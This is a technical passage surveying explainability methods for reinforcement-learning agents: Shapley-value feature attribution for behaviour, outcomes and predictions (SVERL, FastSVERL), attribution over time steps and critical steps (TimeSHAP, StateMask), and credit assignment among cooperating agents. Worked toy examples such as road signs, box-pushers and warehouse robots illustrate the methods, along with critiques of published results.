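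Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies limited to the features in $C$. They rejected retraining the agent without the missing features because the new agent would be solving a different problem and might have little in common with a poorly trained original. They also rejected feeding the original network a special "unknown" value because it was never trained on that value.

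*Outcome* is the return that the agent obtains on average from state $s$. To measure a feature's effect on it, SVERL hides the feature in $s$ only and lets the original policy run everywhere else:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C)=\mathbb E_\mu\left[G_t\mid S_t=s\right],\qquad \mu(s',a)=\begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s^a(C)&\text{if } s'=s,\\ \pi(s',a)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward, and $\mu$ is the altered policy. Since nothing else changes, any difference in the return must come from what the agent did in $s$.

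*Prediction* is an estimate $\hat v^\pi(s)$ of the return, made by the agent's own value network or by an observer. SVERL averages it in the same way as the action probabilities:

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s').$$

In this case, hiding a feature makes the forecast vaguer but doesn't change anyone's actions.

### The road-sign example

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three targets with a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each action subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the destination adds 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the episode with a return of −1, but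 turning left at the first junction leads to another route of the same length.

| Junction | Target | Nothing known | Only direction known | Only distance known | Both known | Direction's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Return predicted | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
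| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return obtained | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Return predicted | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The car makes half of its decisions at each junction, so without a sign it turns left or right with equal probability. Either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart and make the car turn as it usually does. At the first junction, the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, but the return is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second junction, a car without the sign turns correctly half the time, for an average return of 4. Reading the sign adds 5 to that average, and the two features share this gain.

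An observer who doesn't know where the car is would predict 8.5. Learning the value of either feature at the first junction lowers this forecast to 8, so both prediction scores are negative, even though the sign didn't make the car do any worse.

The zero outcome scores at the first junction depend on how the car would behave after a left turn, which it never takes when the sign is in view. If it got lost on that route, turning without seeing the sign would lower the return, and the sign would get a positive outcome score.

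The conditional filling-in has the same drawback here as for single predictions: it can credit an input the policy ignores. Suppose the car's policy uses only the arrow, and the car guesses when it can't observe it. The direction should then get all the credit, which is 0.5 for behaviour at the first junction and 5 for the return at the second, but SVERL's usual rule would still give half of it to the distance. Beechey and colleagues prefer this rule to the marginal version partly because, they argue, most neural networks use every input to some degree, so guaranteeing zero credit for unused inputs is rarely useful.

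An input can affect a robot's behaviour much more than its outcome. In the conditional version of the doorway example, the empty doorway and the other robot's heading each scored 0.2 for the probability of driving on. If the delivery is ten steps away and the doorway stays empty while the robot waits, the two inputs together raise the return only from 0.895 to 0.903, so each has an outcome score of 0.004.

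Averaging such scores over an agent's experience doesn't always give a useful summary. The direction's score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so the average is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is zero for every feature, action and policy when it is weighted by the steady-state distribution. Scores for predictions also average to zero, but scores for outcomes don't have to.

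### Why SHAP on a value function does not explain performance

Several groups have applied SHAP to a value function, with applications including power-grid emergencies and traffic signals. A value function estimates the return of the original policy, which has access to every feature. Hiding an input from the value function changes this estimate but not the agent's behaviour, so the attributions don't show which inputs help the agent succeed, although SHAP seems a natural way to find out.

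In a tic-tac-toe example by Beechey and colleagues, the agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent. Losing earns −1 and drawing earns 0. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero from every position the agent reaches. In the position they analyse, the agent must mark the bottom-centre square or lose.

The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that could not observe them might play elsewhere and lose. The prediction scores are zero for all nine squares, because the forecast is a draw no matter which squares are known. Someone who used the prediction scores to explain performance would conclude that the opponent's marks didn't matter.

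The opposite mistake is also possible, where a feature gets a nonzero score even though knowing it doesn't change the agent's return. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues used a small grid where moving north is best in all four squares. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. In a lower square, the vertical coordinate has a SHAP value of −0.5 for the forecast return, because knowing it lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north without knowing either coordinate, and would still obtain 8.

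In the 2025 version's example from the code-breaking game Mastermind, a single clue gets a positive outcome score and a negative prediction score. The secret code is AB, and the agent first guesses AA. The clue that one letter is in the right place leaves two possible codes, AB and BA. The outcome score is positive because the clue helps the agent choose its next guess. The prediction score is negative because a clue of zero would have been better for the agent, leaving only BB.

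Scores for the action probability don't measure performance either. In another grid from the 2023 paper, knowing the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than knowing the vertical one does, but it also makes the worst action more likely. This cancels its advantage, so the two coordinates contribute equally to the return.

A plausible explanation is easy to find for any of these numbers. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more to its performance than its horizontal one. They explained that a taxi with access only to its horizontal position might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place and lose 10 points. In the 2025 extension, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' contributions. They say the original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the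 feature combinations that go into a Shapley value.

They were more careful with the puzzle game Minesweeper, where unopened squares that hid mines received negative outcome scores. The obvious guess was that the agent is more likely to open such a square when it observes that the square is unopened. To check this, they computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square, and the unopened squares received positive scores. This supports the guess, though they point out that the outcome scores alone did not guarantee it.

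### When a feature matters only later

In the taxi game, the destination is of no use until the passenger is on board, when it becomes essential. Before the pick-up, its outcome score is slightly negative, because a taxi that observes the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to set off for the destination. The low early score is correct for what it measures, since SVERL hides the feature only in the current state and the taxi can observe it again in the next one. It does not mean that the taxi could do without the destination.

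Beechey and colleagues therefore also define a version that hides the feature in every state. It measures the feature's contribution to performance now and in all later states:

$$v^{\text{global}}(C)=\mathbb E_{\pi_C}\left[G_t\mid S_t=s\right].$$

The policy $\pi_C$ uses only the features in $C$ at every step. To apply this version to the first road sign, suppose the left-hand route also has a second junction where a wrong turn ends the trip. A car that can't read any signs then reaches its destination half the time, for an average return of 3, while a car with either feature alone gets the full 8. Direction and distance now get 2.5 each at the first junction, where the local version gave them zero.

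These scores show how much the car needs signs from the first turn onward, which is useful for deciding whether to install a better camera, but they no longer explain the first turn itself. A feature can have no effect on the current choice and still get a high score because a choice three steps later depends on it.

Even the local version can affect later steps, because it hides the feature every time the agent is in the explained state. In a grid from the 2025 extension, the agent must go east and then north to reach the goal, for a return of 6. If both its coordinates are hidden in the first square, it goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise hits a wall. Each collision reduces the return by 1 and leaves the agent in the same square, with its coordinates still hidden. It collides six times on average, so the expected return is 0.

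Knowing the horizontal coordinate restores the full return of 6, while knowing the vertical one gives a return of 4. The scores are therefore 4 for the horizontal coordinate and 2 for the vertical. If the agent lost its coordinates for only one step, the scores would be about 0.76 and 0.10, so the horizontal coordinate would count about eight times as much as the vertical one instead of twice as much. Someone asking about a single decision may well mean the one-step version.

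An outcome score also doesn't show when the consequences arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) splits an action's value into the outcome expected at each future step, assuming that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. It does this for the chosen action and for alternatives. At the doorway, driving on might mean an 80% chance of delivery in ten steps and a 20% chance of delivery in fifteen, after a jam. Waiting might mean delivery in eleven steps for certain. With the discount used earlier, both actions are worth about 0.895, but the timelines show that only driving on has an uncertain delivery time. The method assigns no credit to input features, so it complements SVERL's scores rather than replacing them.

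### Learning the scores with FastSVERL

The exact computation averages over all states for every subset of features, so the work grows in proportion to $2^n\times|S|$ for $n$ features and $|S|$ states. Outcomes are harder to explain because each combination of a state and a subset defines a different altered policy, and the return of each policy has to be estimated. Eight features and 53 states give 13,568 such policies. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board with about 175,000 states as near the limit of exact Shapley computation, and they still estimated its returns by rollouts.

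Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to produce the scores. For behaviour it uses two networks:

1. The first learns the characteristic function. It receives a state with some features blanked out and tries to predict the action probability that the policy gives for the full state. Several states can look the same after the blanking, so the network can't get them all right. The answer that minimises its squared error is their average, which is exactly the characteristic value.
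2. The second learns the Shapley values. It outputs one score per feature, and training pushes the scores of each subset $C$ to add up to the difference between knowing $C$ and knowing nothing. The subsets follow Kernel SHAP's weights, and a final correction makes all the scores add up to the correct total.

Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return of an agent that acts on partial information in the explained state and normally in all other states. This network takes the explained state and the set of hidden features as extra inputs, so a single network can cover all the altered policies. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the Shapley network.

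Beechey and Şimşek checked the scores against exact values in Mastermind-222, a small version of the game with eight features and 53 states. In 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome Shapley values. A mean squared error of exactly 0.01 would mean a typical error of about 0.1, which is large for a score like the road sign's 0.25, though the actual errors may be much smaller. A Shapley network trained on an approximate characteristic function was also less accurate than one trained on exact values, so errors carry over from one network to the next.

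For larger games they could only measure whether training converged. They trained the behaviour networks on three versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states. The characteristic network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the Shapley network 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the games grew. In a separate series of grid worlds, however, the number of updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. One possible reason for the difference is that a trained agent visits only a small fraction of the states in a very large game.

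According to the paper, this convergence does not measure accuracy against the true scores. The first network's loss can't reach zero even in theory, and a low loss for the second means only that its scores fit the first network's approximations.

Beechey and Şimşek's sample explanation from the largest game illustrates the problem. The agent has to find a four-letter code made of A, B and C. Its first guess, AACA, had one letter in the right place and none misplaced. Three later guesses, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, received the highest scores for its next choice, CCCB, while the first guess was scored as neutral. They consider this logical, arguing that the first guess is now redundant.

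But the three later guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue from the first guess rules out CCBC. The agent may have chosen without using that clue, or the learned scores may be wrong. Nobody can compute the exact scores for a game of this size to find out.

The paper also tests a variant without the first network. Whenever training requires a characteristic value, this variant draws one state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability in that state. Individual samples are noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In Mastermind-222, the variant halved the training time and gave results as accurate as training on exact characteristic values.

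Another experiment trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. When the agent's policy changed quickly, the error rose sharply with one or two explanation updates per policy update but stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. If the networks lag behind the policy, their scores would describe an earlier version of the agent.

### Crediting past observations

SVERL treats a decision as a response to the current state, but an agent with a partial view may be reacting to something it observed earlier. Such agents often have a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory, stored as a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Treating this memory as one more input would show that it mattered, but not which past event the agent was reacting to.

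*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts Kernel SHAP to sequential inputs. It arranges the input history as a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each time step. It switches off different combinations of columns, records the network's output each time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores of the time steps. It can also score individual cells, or rows to show which features mattered over the whole history.

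Bento and colleagues applied their method to a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. When the network flagged a sequence as fraud, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the fraud score on average, so explaining that event alone would have missed more than half of the score. Events in the distant past mattered so little that the researchers could cut the sequences to 10% of their length. The client's age had a notably high attribution score, and a later check confirmed that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

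A fraud model may produce one output for a whole sequence, but a policy produces an output at every step. *IT-SHAP*, a variant of TimeSHAP, explains each intermediate output in terms of the steps up to that point. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) uses it to explain predictions about patients in intensive care. The same method would suit a robot that chooses an action at every step.

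Integrated Gradients can also handle memory if one writes out the recurrent network as one long calculation, with a copy of the network for each time step. Derivatives then pass back through the copies to the earlier inputs. The baseline is an entire history, such as one in which no other robot ever came into view.

Suppose the doorway robot's memory is a number that jumps to 1 when another robot comes into view and shrinks by a fifth at each step when no robot is in view. The probability of waiting is 0.1 plus 0.8 times this number. Two steps after the second robot crossed the view, the memory is at 0.64 and the probability of waiting is 0.61. With the empty history as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire increase of 0.51 to the observation from two steps ago and none to the current observation. TimeSHAP would give the same scores if it switched off a step by replacing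 it with an empty view.

Both methods alter one part of the record and keep the rest, including everything the robot observed afterwards. Keeping the rest fixed is a stronger assumption for an agent than for a fraud detector, because the agent's earlier actions helped produce its later observations. If the second robot had not crossed the view, the first might not have slowed down, in which case it would now be somewhere else. The score of 0.51 therefore measures how the network uses its record of the past. Predicting the counterfactual episode, in which the crossing never happened, requires a model of the warehouse.

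A feature can also affect later actions through the robot's memory. The robot may store an observation that doesn't change its current action but affects a turn several steps later. The observation's score for the current action would be zero, and its influence would appear only in an explanation of the later turn that included observations from far enough back.

### Finding the steps that decided an episode

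After a failed delivery, a supervisor may want to know which step to look at before asking about its inputs. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), mentioned earlier, identifies the steps that matter most for predicting an episode's final reward. Its model combines a Gaussian process, which predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones, with a simpler predictor that people can interpret. Guo and colleagues tested it on Atari video games and simulated robots.

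EDGE works from recorded episodes and never changes what the agent did. Like SVERL's prediction scores, its scores can therefore be high for a step that reliably signals defeat but did not cause it. In the video game Pong, the agent is certain to lose the point once the ball passes the paddle, but its mistake came earlier, when it moved the wrong way. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) adds that EDGE needs a learned predictor and can measure importance only for the final reward. Its own method, HXP, evaluates what happens when the agent takes a different action at a given step. HXP can also measure importance for other events, such as entering a particular corridor, but it needs the environment's transition rules.

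*StateMask* (Cheng et al., 2023) intervenes in the agent's behaviour instead. It trains a second network, the *mask*, that determines at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. The mask learns to impose random actions at as many steps as possible without reducing the final reward. The critical steps are those where it lets the agent act normally.

*RICE* (2024) simplifies StateMask's training by giving the mask a small bonus each time it replaces the agent's action with a random one. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action unchanged. According to the paper, this version is about as faithful as the original and much faster to train.

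In the road-sign example, the mask would learn to randomise the first turn, because doing so receives the bonus without lowering the expected return. Randomising the second turn lowers the expected return from 9 to 4, so the mask would not randomise it as long as the bonus is less than 5. The second turn would then count as critical, which agrees with SVERL's outcome scores. But with a bonus above 5, neither turn would count as critical, so the result depends partly on the bonus the researcher chooses.

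A more serious difficulty arises when one step can make up for another. Suppose the robot can avoid a jam by turning off at either of two crossings. A random action at one crossing does little harm if the robot acts normally at the other, but random actions at both may cause a jam. A mask chosen to randomise as many steps as possible would randomise the action at one crossing and leave the other unchanged, even if the two are equally important. Shapley values would divide the credit between the two steps, but computing them requires testing many more combinations.

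StateMask randomises the agent's actions at some steps, keeps its policy fixed at the others, and lets the environment respond to the random actions. If a random action sends the first robot into a side aisle, the second may take the doorway, wait or look for another route. A step can therefore count as critical because of how the second robot reacts, even if the random action would barely have harmed the first robot's own task.

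## How can the influence of the other agents be measured?

Another agent can influence a decision in two ways. It can change what the deciding agent chooses, as when the second robot's approach makes the first one wait. It can also change the outcome of that choice, as when the second robot brakes and prevents a jam. Feature attribution can measure the first kind of influence by scoring the inputs that describe the other agent. Most methods for measuring the second kind score whole agents by comparing the team's rewards with and without them.

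### Inputs that describe another agent

An observation may contain a dozen numbers about the second robot and only one about the first robot's own load. A supervisor who asks whether the first robot waited because of the second wants one score for the dozen numbers about the second. One could add up their individual scores, or *group* the features by agent, so that all the features describing the second robot become a single player that is either known or unknown as a whole.

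Adding up the Shapley values of another agent's features can give a different result from treating those features as one group. Suppose the first robot drives on with a probability of 0.9 if the doorway is empty, the other robot faces away and the first robot's own shelf is light, and never drives on otherwise. Compared with a baseline where none of the three conditions holds, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.3. The first two features describe the other robot, so their values add up to 0.6. With grouping, there are only two players, the other robot and the load. Each gets 0.45, because the first robot drives on only if both meet the conditions.

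The sum also depends on how the designers encoded the other robot. If they had used nine features that all had to be right, their scores would add up to 0.81, while the grouped score would still be 0.45. Grouping is therefore better for questions about agents. It also rules out some impossible inputs, such as a robot that has a heading but no position.

Some observations are easier to group by agent than others. *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2024) uses a predator–prey task in which each predator observes the relative position of every other predator, so separate inputs describe each teammate. A warehouse robot observes cells, so the cells in the second robot's group have to change as that robot moves. This may be impossible if the inputs record that a robot is present but not which one. An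 empty cell is also evidence of where the second robot is, but it isn't clear which robot's group that cell belongs to.

The measured influence also depends on whether one explains the first robot's policy or a centralised critic, whose inputs can include the second robot's action. Suppose the critic's forecast for driving on is 0.904 if the second robot waits and 0.860 if it drives too. The second robot's action then changes the forecast by 0.044. The same action scores zero for the first robot's policy, because the robots choose at the same moment and the first doesn't observe the second's choice.

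Scores for the return, such as SVERL's outcome scores, also depend on the other agents' policies. Suppose the first robot observes the second one coming through the doorway and waits, for a return of 0.895. If we hide the second robot from the first, the first drives on, and the score for observing the second robot depends on how the second robot reacts. If it keeps driving, the two jam and the return falls to 0.860, so the score is 0.035. If it brakes, the return rises to 0.904, so the score is −0.009.

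### PEIM: reading tactics from recent decisions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) applies local, model-agnostic methods to teams of trained agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. The paper's framework, PEIM, records the agents' recent decisions and displays the most influential features and actions, so that a viewer can follow a pattern over several steps. Shawon and colleagues report that this let them identify individual behaviour, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and team tactics, such as grouping and concentrating fire on one enemy.

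The abstract presents these patterns as evidence that the explanations match human reasoning, but gives no figures for accuracy. Recognising a tactic does not establish that the agents influenced each other. Five units that all attack the enemy with the lowest health will concentrate their fire even if each one ignores its teammates. Testing for influence would require altering the inputs that describe the teammates and checking whether the units still choose the same target.

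### Agents as the players

To measure an agent's effect on the team's result, one can make the agents themselves the players of the Shapley game. The characteristic function gives each subset $C$ of the team the reward it can be expected to earn:

$$v(C)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; \text{agents in } C \text{ follow their trained policies, all others a replacement}\Bigr].$$

The Shapley value averages what an agent adds to the team over all the orders in which the agents could join. A simpler measure, *leave-one-out*, compares only the full team with the team without that agent.

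Suppose three agents all push a heavy box, and the team earns 10 if at least two of them push. If absent agents stand idle, the first agent to join adds nothing, the second adds 10 and the third adds nothing. Each agent is equally likely to join first, second or third, so its Shapley value is 10/3. Its leave-one-out score is 0, because the other two can move the box without it.

The scores change if the replacements push half the time. Three such replacements earn 5 on average, since at least two of them push in half of all cases. One trained agent with two replacements earns 7.5 on average. A trained agent that joins first or second now adds 2.5, so its Shapley value falls to 5/3.

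| Absent agents | No trained agents | One | Two | Three | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Push half the time | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Always push | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand idle, and the others then stop pushing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10/3 |

In every row, the same three agents push the same box and earn 10. The leave-one-out score of 0 correctly shows that the team could do without any one agent, but someone might wrongly conclude that it could do without all three. The Shapley value divides the difference between what the trained team earns and what the replacements would earn, which is 10 in the first row and 5 in the second.

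In the last row, the agents have learned to push only while both teammates are pushing. Removing any one of them now loses the team the full 10, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 30 for a team that earned 10. The Shapley values are the same as in the first row, although the teams behave very differently when an agent is missing.

### Ways to make an agent absent

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compares three ways to replace the actions of an agent that is absent from the team. The absent agent can do nothing, take random actions, or copy the action of a randomly chosen agent that is still in the team. Copying makes sense only if the agents have similar roles, and it is undefined when the team is empty because there is nobody to copy.

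Heuillet and colleagues recommend replacing agents with ones that do nothing, because agents that act randomly interfere with the game. In Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples that stop growing back if a tree is picked bare, the Shapley values with idle replacements differed from those with random ones by 73.1 units of reward on average. Heuillet and colleagues explain that random agents incur penalties, which lower the team's reward and therefore the Shapley values.

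This explanation doesn't fit the mathematics. Exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up entirely of replacements. The full team contains no replacements, so penalties for random agents would lower only the second reward and therefore raise the total. If the values are lower with random replacements, a team of random agents must earn more than a team of idle ones, perhaps because it picks some apples by accident.

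Replacing an agent's actions with doing nothing has its own problems. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* that an idle agent can obstruct the others and remains in their observations. For example, if a warehouse robot's idle replacement stopped in the doorway, it could hold up the whole team, and the real robot would then get a high score just for keeping out of the way. Some simulators also have no action for doing nothing.

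Another option is to replace the agent's policy with a substitute, such as an earlier and weaker version of the agent. The score then measures how much better the agent is than that version, which may be what a developer wants to know. One could also remove the agent from the simulation, but few simulators allow this, and the other agents may never have trained in a smaller team.

Heuillet's and Ruggeri's groups both define the empty team's value as zero, which would make the Shapley values add up to the full team's reward. But in their experiments, the empty team's value isn't always zero. In Ruggeri's version of predator–prey, the reward at each step includes the negative distance between the prey and the nearest predator, so a team that stands idle far from the prey earns a negative reward. The Shapley values then add up to more than the full team's reward.

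### What the first experiments found

Heuillet and colleagues tested their method on three trained predators chasing a faster prey. Each predator's Shapley value is an average over 1,000 randomly drawn teams. For each team, they simulated one episode with the predator and one without it. They repeated this for five separately trained teams. The Shapley values ranked the predators in the same order as the number of times each one caught the prey. When they changed the predators' speeds to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the fastest caught the prey most often and had the highest Shapley value.

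They also compared the sampled scores with exact ones, computed from the average reward of every possible team over 1,000 episodes. The difference was 5% on average with equal speeds. With unequal speeds, it was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose score was close to zero. Since the exact scores use the same replacements as the sampled ones, this comparison measures only sampling error, not how well the replacements stand in for an absent agent.

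Sampling saves little computation in such a small team. The exact calculation needs eight teams and thus 8,000 episodes, while the sampled scores need 6,000. The savings grow with more agents, because each additional agent doubles the number of teams. Even with sampling, scoring five agents in Harvest took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

The most convincing result came from Harvest with six agents. Five had similar Shapley values, and the sixth had a value close to zero. The researchers then deleted the sixth agent from the map. The team's total reward stayed at about 450, and the other five agents' values hardly changed. Unlike the comparison with exact scores, this test removed the agent. It was an easy case, though, because anyone watching the game could see that the sixth agent wandered without picking apples. The researchers also suggest training only five agents from scratch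 as a possible saving, but the result doesn't establish that they would do as well.

### Scores for one moment in an episode

Heuillet and colleagues stress that their scores are averages and can't explain a single episode or action. Ruggeri and colleagues adapted the method to score an agent from one particular state onward:

1. Draw a random team without the agent, using the probabilities in the Shapley formula.
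2. Simulate the rest of the episode from the chosen state, with all absent agents doing nothing.
3. Simulate it again from the same state with the agent added, using the same random seed so that fewer chance events differ between the two runs.
4. Repeat this for several teams and average the differences in total reward.

These scores are local to a state, but they don't isolate a single decision, because an absent agent stays idle until the end of the episode. At the doorway, the score would therefore measure what the first robot contributes during the rest of its trip, including the delivery. Scoring the wait alone would require replacing only the robot's next action and letting it act normally afterwards.

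The group tested the accuracy of its estimates on three predators in a simulator without randomness, where one run per team gives exact scores. Over 1,000 episodes, estimates from one to four sampled teams were consistently closer to the exact scores than estimates from SQDDPG, an algorithm that learns Shapley values during training. SQDDPG's estimates were only slightly better than random numbers.

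The test favours the new method in two ways. SQDDPG estimates discounted rewards, while the exact scores are undiscounted. With three predators, an agent can join only four teams, so a few samples cover much of the calculation. Ruggeri's group also argues that scores learned in training are accurate only if training went well, which makes them least reliable for finding faults in badly trained agents.

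In one recorded episode, the predator that started closest to the prey had the highest score at first. The prey then moved away from it and towards the other two, whose scores rose relative to the first predator's. One of those two later fell behind, and its score stayed near zero for the rest of the episode. Just before the catch, the scores of the remaining two predators dropped sharply. Both were so close to the prey that if one had stopped, the other would have caught it almost at once. Like the box-pushers, they could stand in for each other, so the predator that made the catch got little credit at that moment.

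The second experiment used a mobile-phone mast with three antennas, each controlled by an agent that can tilt it up or down by one degree or leave it alone. The reward is the percentage of users with good reception. When an agent is treated as absent, its antenna is switched off, which none of the agents can do. The scores therefore measure the value of having the antenna, and much of that value would remain even if its agent never chose a good angle. In one episode, the antenna covering the largest area had the highest score, although another antenna had a higher percentage of well-served users.

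Averaged over whole episodes, the antennas' scores were closely proportional to the number of users each one served. When the three antennas served 4, 8 and 16 users, the cosine similarity was 0.9997, where 1 means identical proportions. Three equal scores would have reached 0.88, so high values are easy to get on this measure, but 0.9997 is still a very close match. In predator–prey, the cosine similarity between the predators' scores and their shares of the catches was 0.9972 with equal speeds and 0.9987 with unequal ones.

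A predator can also help without making the catch, for example by blocking an escape route, so its share of catches is an imperfect check on its contribution. When the predators had unequal speeds in Ruggeri's experiment, neither the catches nor the scores followed those speeds, unlike in Heuillet's. The scores depend on how a particular team has learned to play as well as on each member's physical abilities.

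### Cheaper scores that leave out one agent at a time

Mahjoub and colleagues propose a leave-one-out measure called Agent Importance, which needs only one comparison per agent and step. They copy the simulation at each step, make one agent do nothing in the copy and record how much the team's immediate reward changes:

$$\text{importance}_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r^t-r^t_{-i}\bigr).$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward if agent $i$ does nothing and the others take their recorded actions. For 20 agents, computing $r^t_{-i}$ for every agent requires 20 copies per step, while the exact Shapley value requires about a million teams. In one test, computing the Shapley values for one step with 20 agents took about two hours.

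However, the measure ignores everything after the current step. In the warehouse, reward arrives only at delivery, so a robot gets credit for the move that delivers its shelf, but none for waiting at a doorway or for clearing a corridor so that another robot can deliver sooner. Teammates also have no time to react to the idle agent.

The researchers compared Agent Importance with Shapley values and with each agent's individual reward, which the agents did not receive. They used the warehouse and Level-Based Foraging, a game where agents collect food and some items require several agents. All three measures were strongly correlated, though Shapley values matched the ranking by individual reward more consistently than Agent Importance did. In a version of the foraging game where the agents had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked them in the expected order.

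Agreement with individual rewards is a lenient test of Agent Importance, because both measures count the contribution of the robot that makes the delivery but not that of the robot that cleared the way. The agreement therefore supports using Agent Importance to estimate which agents collect the rewards, but not which agents made those rewards possible.

Mahjoub and colleagues also used their measure to study why one training algorithm, MAA2C, did better than another, MAPPO, in the foraging game. They found that importance was spread more evenly among the agents trained with MAA2C, and suggest that this may explain the difference. However, the more even spread could also be a result of better play, and the plots for this comparison come from a single training run.

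In a StarCraft battle with different types of units, the importance scores formed clear groups. According to the paper, the best strategy requires some marines to die early, after which they can't add to the team's reward. Such a marine gets a low average score even if its death won the battle, because the benefit comes after it dies.

*Myerson values* are Shapley values for players linked by a graph, where a team can cooperate only if the graph connects its members, directly or through other members. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez applied them to cooperative agents as another way to reduce the computation that ordinary Shapley values require.

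Suppose the three box-pushers form a chain in which the outer two can coordinate only through the middle one. With idle replacements, the outer two now earn nothing on their own. The middle agent gets a credit of 20/3, and each of the others gets 5/3. If the graph is right, the middle agent's extra credit reflects its position in the chain. But if the outer agents can push together without the middle one, the extra credit comes entirely from a mistake in the graph.

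### Leave-one-out in a learned causal model

The methods described so far need a simulator to run a team without one of its agents. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes a framework that uses recorded episodes instead. The framework learns a structural causal model from these episodes, replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, and uses the model to predict how the other agents and the environment would respond. The agent's score is the actual outcome minus the average predicted outcome. The framework can also use Shapley values.

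This leave-one-out score accounts for the teammates' reactions only as the model predicts them. If the records contain no episode in which one box-pusher stopped, the model's prediction of whether the others would carry on is only a guess.

MACIE also scores pairs of agents for *synergy*. It takes the team's outcome and subtracts the outcome with both agents removed and each agent's individual score. Weinberg interprets a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. The formula gives the opposite result in simple cases. Each of the three box-pushers has an individual score of 0, and the team earns nothing with any two of them removed, so the synergy of any pair is 10. Yet the two are redundant, since the team can do without either one. If there are only two agents and the box needs both, each has an individual score of 10 and their synergy is −10, even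 though they have to cooperate to move the box.

A second measure, the synergy index, compares the team's outcome with the sum of what each agent achieves when all the others follow the baseline. It divides the difference by the larger of the two amounts. For the box-pushers, the index is 1, its maximum for positive outcomes, if absent agents stand idle. If absent agents push half the time, each agent achieves 7.5 with two replacements, so the sum is 22.5 and the index is −0.56. The same team appears strongly cooperative with the first baseline and uncooperative with the second, because the sum counts the replacements' own contribution three times.

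Weinberg evaluated the framework on 90 episodes from four scenarios and reported an average score size of 5.07, a synergy index of up to 0.461 and a running time of 0.79 seconds per data set. The running time is impressive, but the size of a score doesn't indicate whether it is right. Checking that would require cases where the agents' true contributions are known.

### Learning which agents can act at random

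Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, extend the idea of StateMask from steps to agents. Their method, EMAI, trains one masking policy for each agent. At every step, this policy uses the agent's observation to decide whether the agent acts normally or is masked, which means it acts at random. The masking policies are trained to keep the team's reward close to its original level, with a small bonus for each masked agent. An agent counts as important at a step if its masking policy is unlikely to randomise its action.

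EMAI trains the masking policies together, so it can account for combinations of agents and for delayed effects. However, it has the same trouble with substitutes as StateMask. Suppose a random box-pusher pushes half the time. Randomising one agent doesn't lower the expected reward, but randomising two lowers it to 7.5. If the bonus for each randomised agent is below 2.5, the best solution is to randomise exactly one. EMAI then rates that agent as unimportant and the other two as important, although all three do the same thing.

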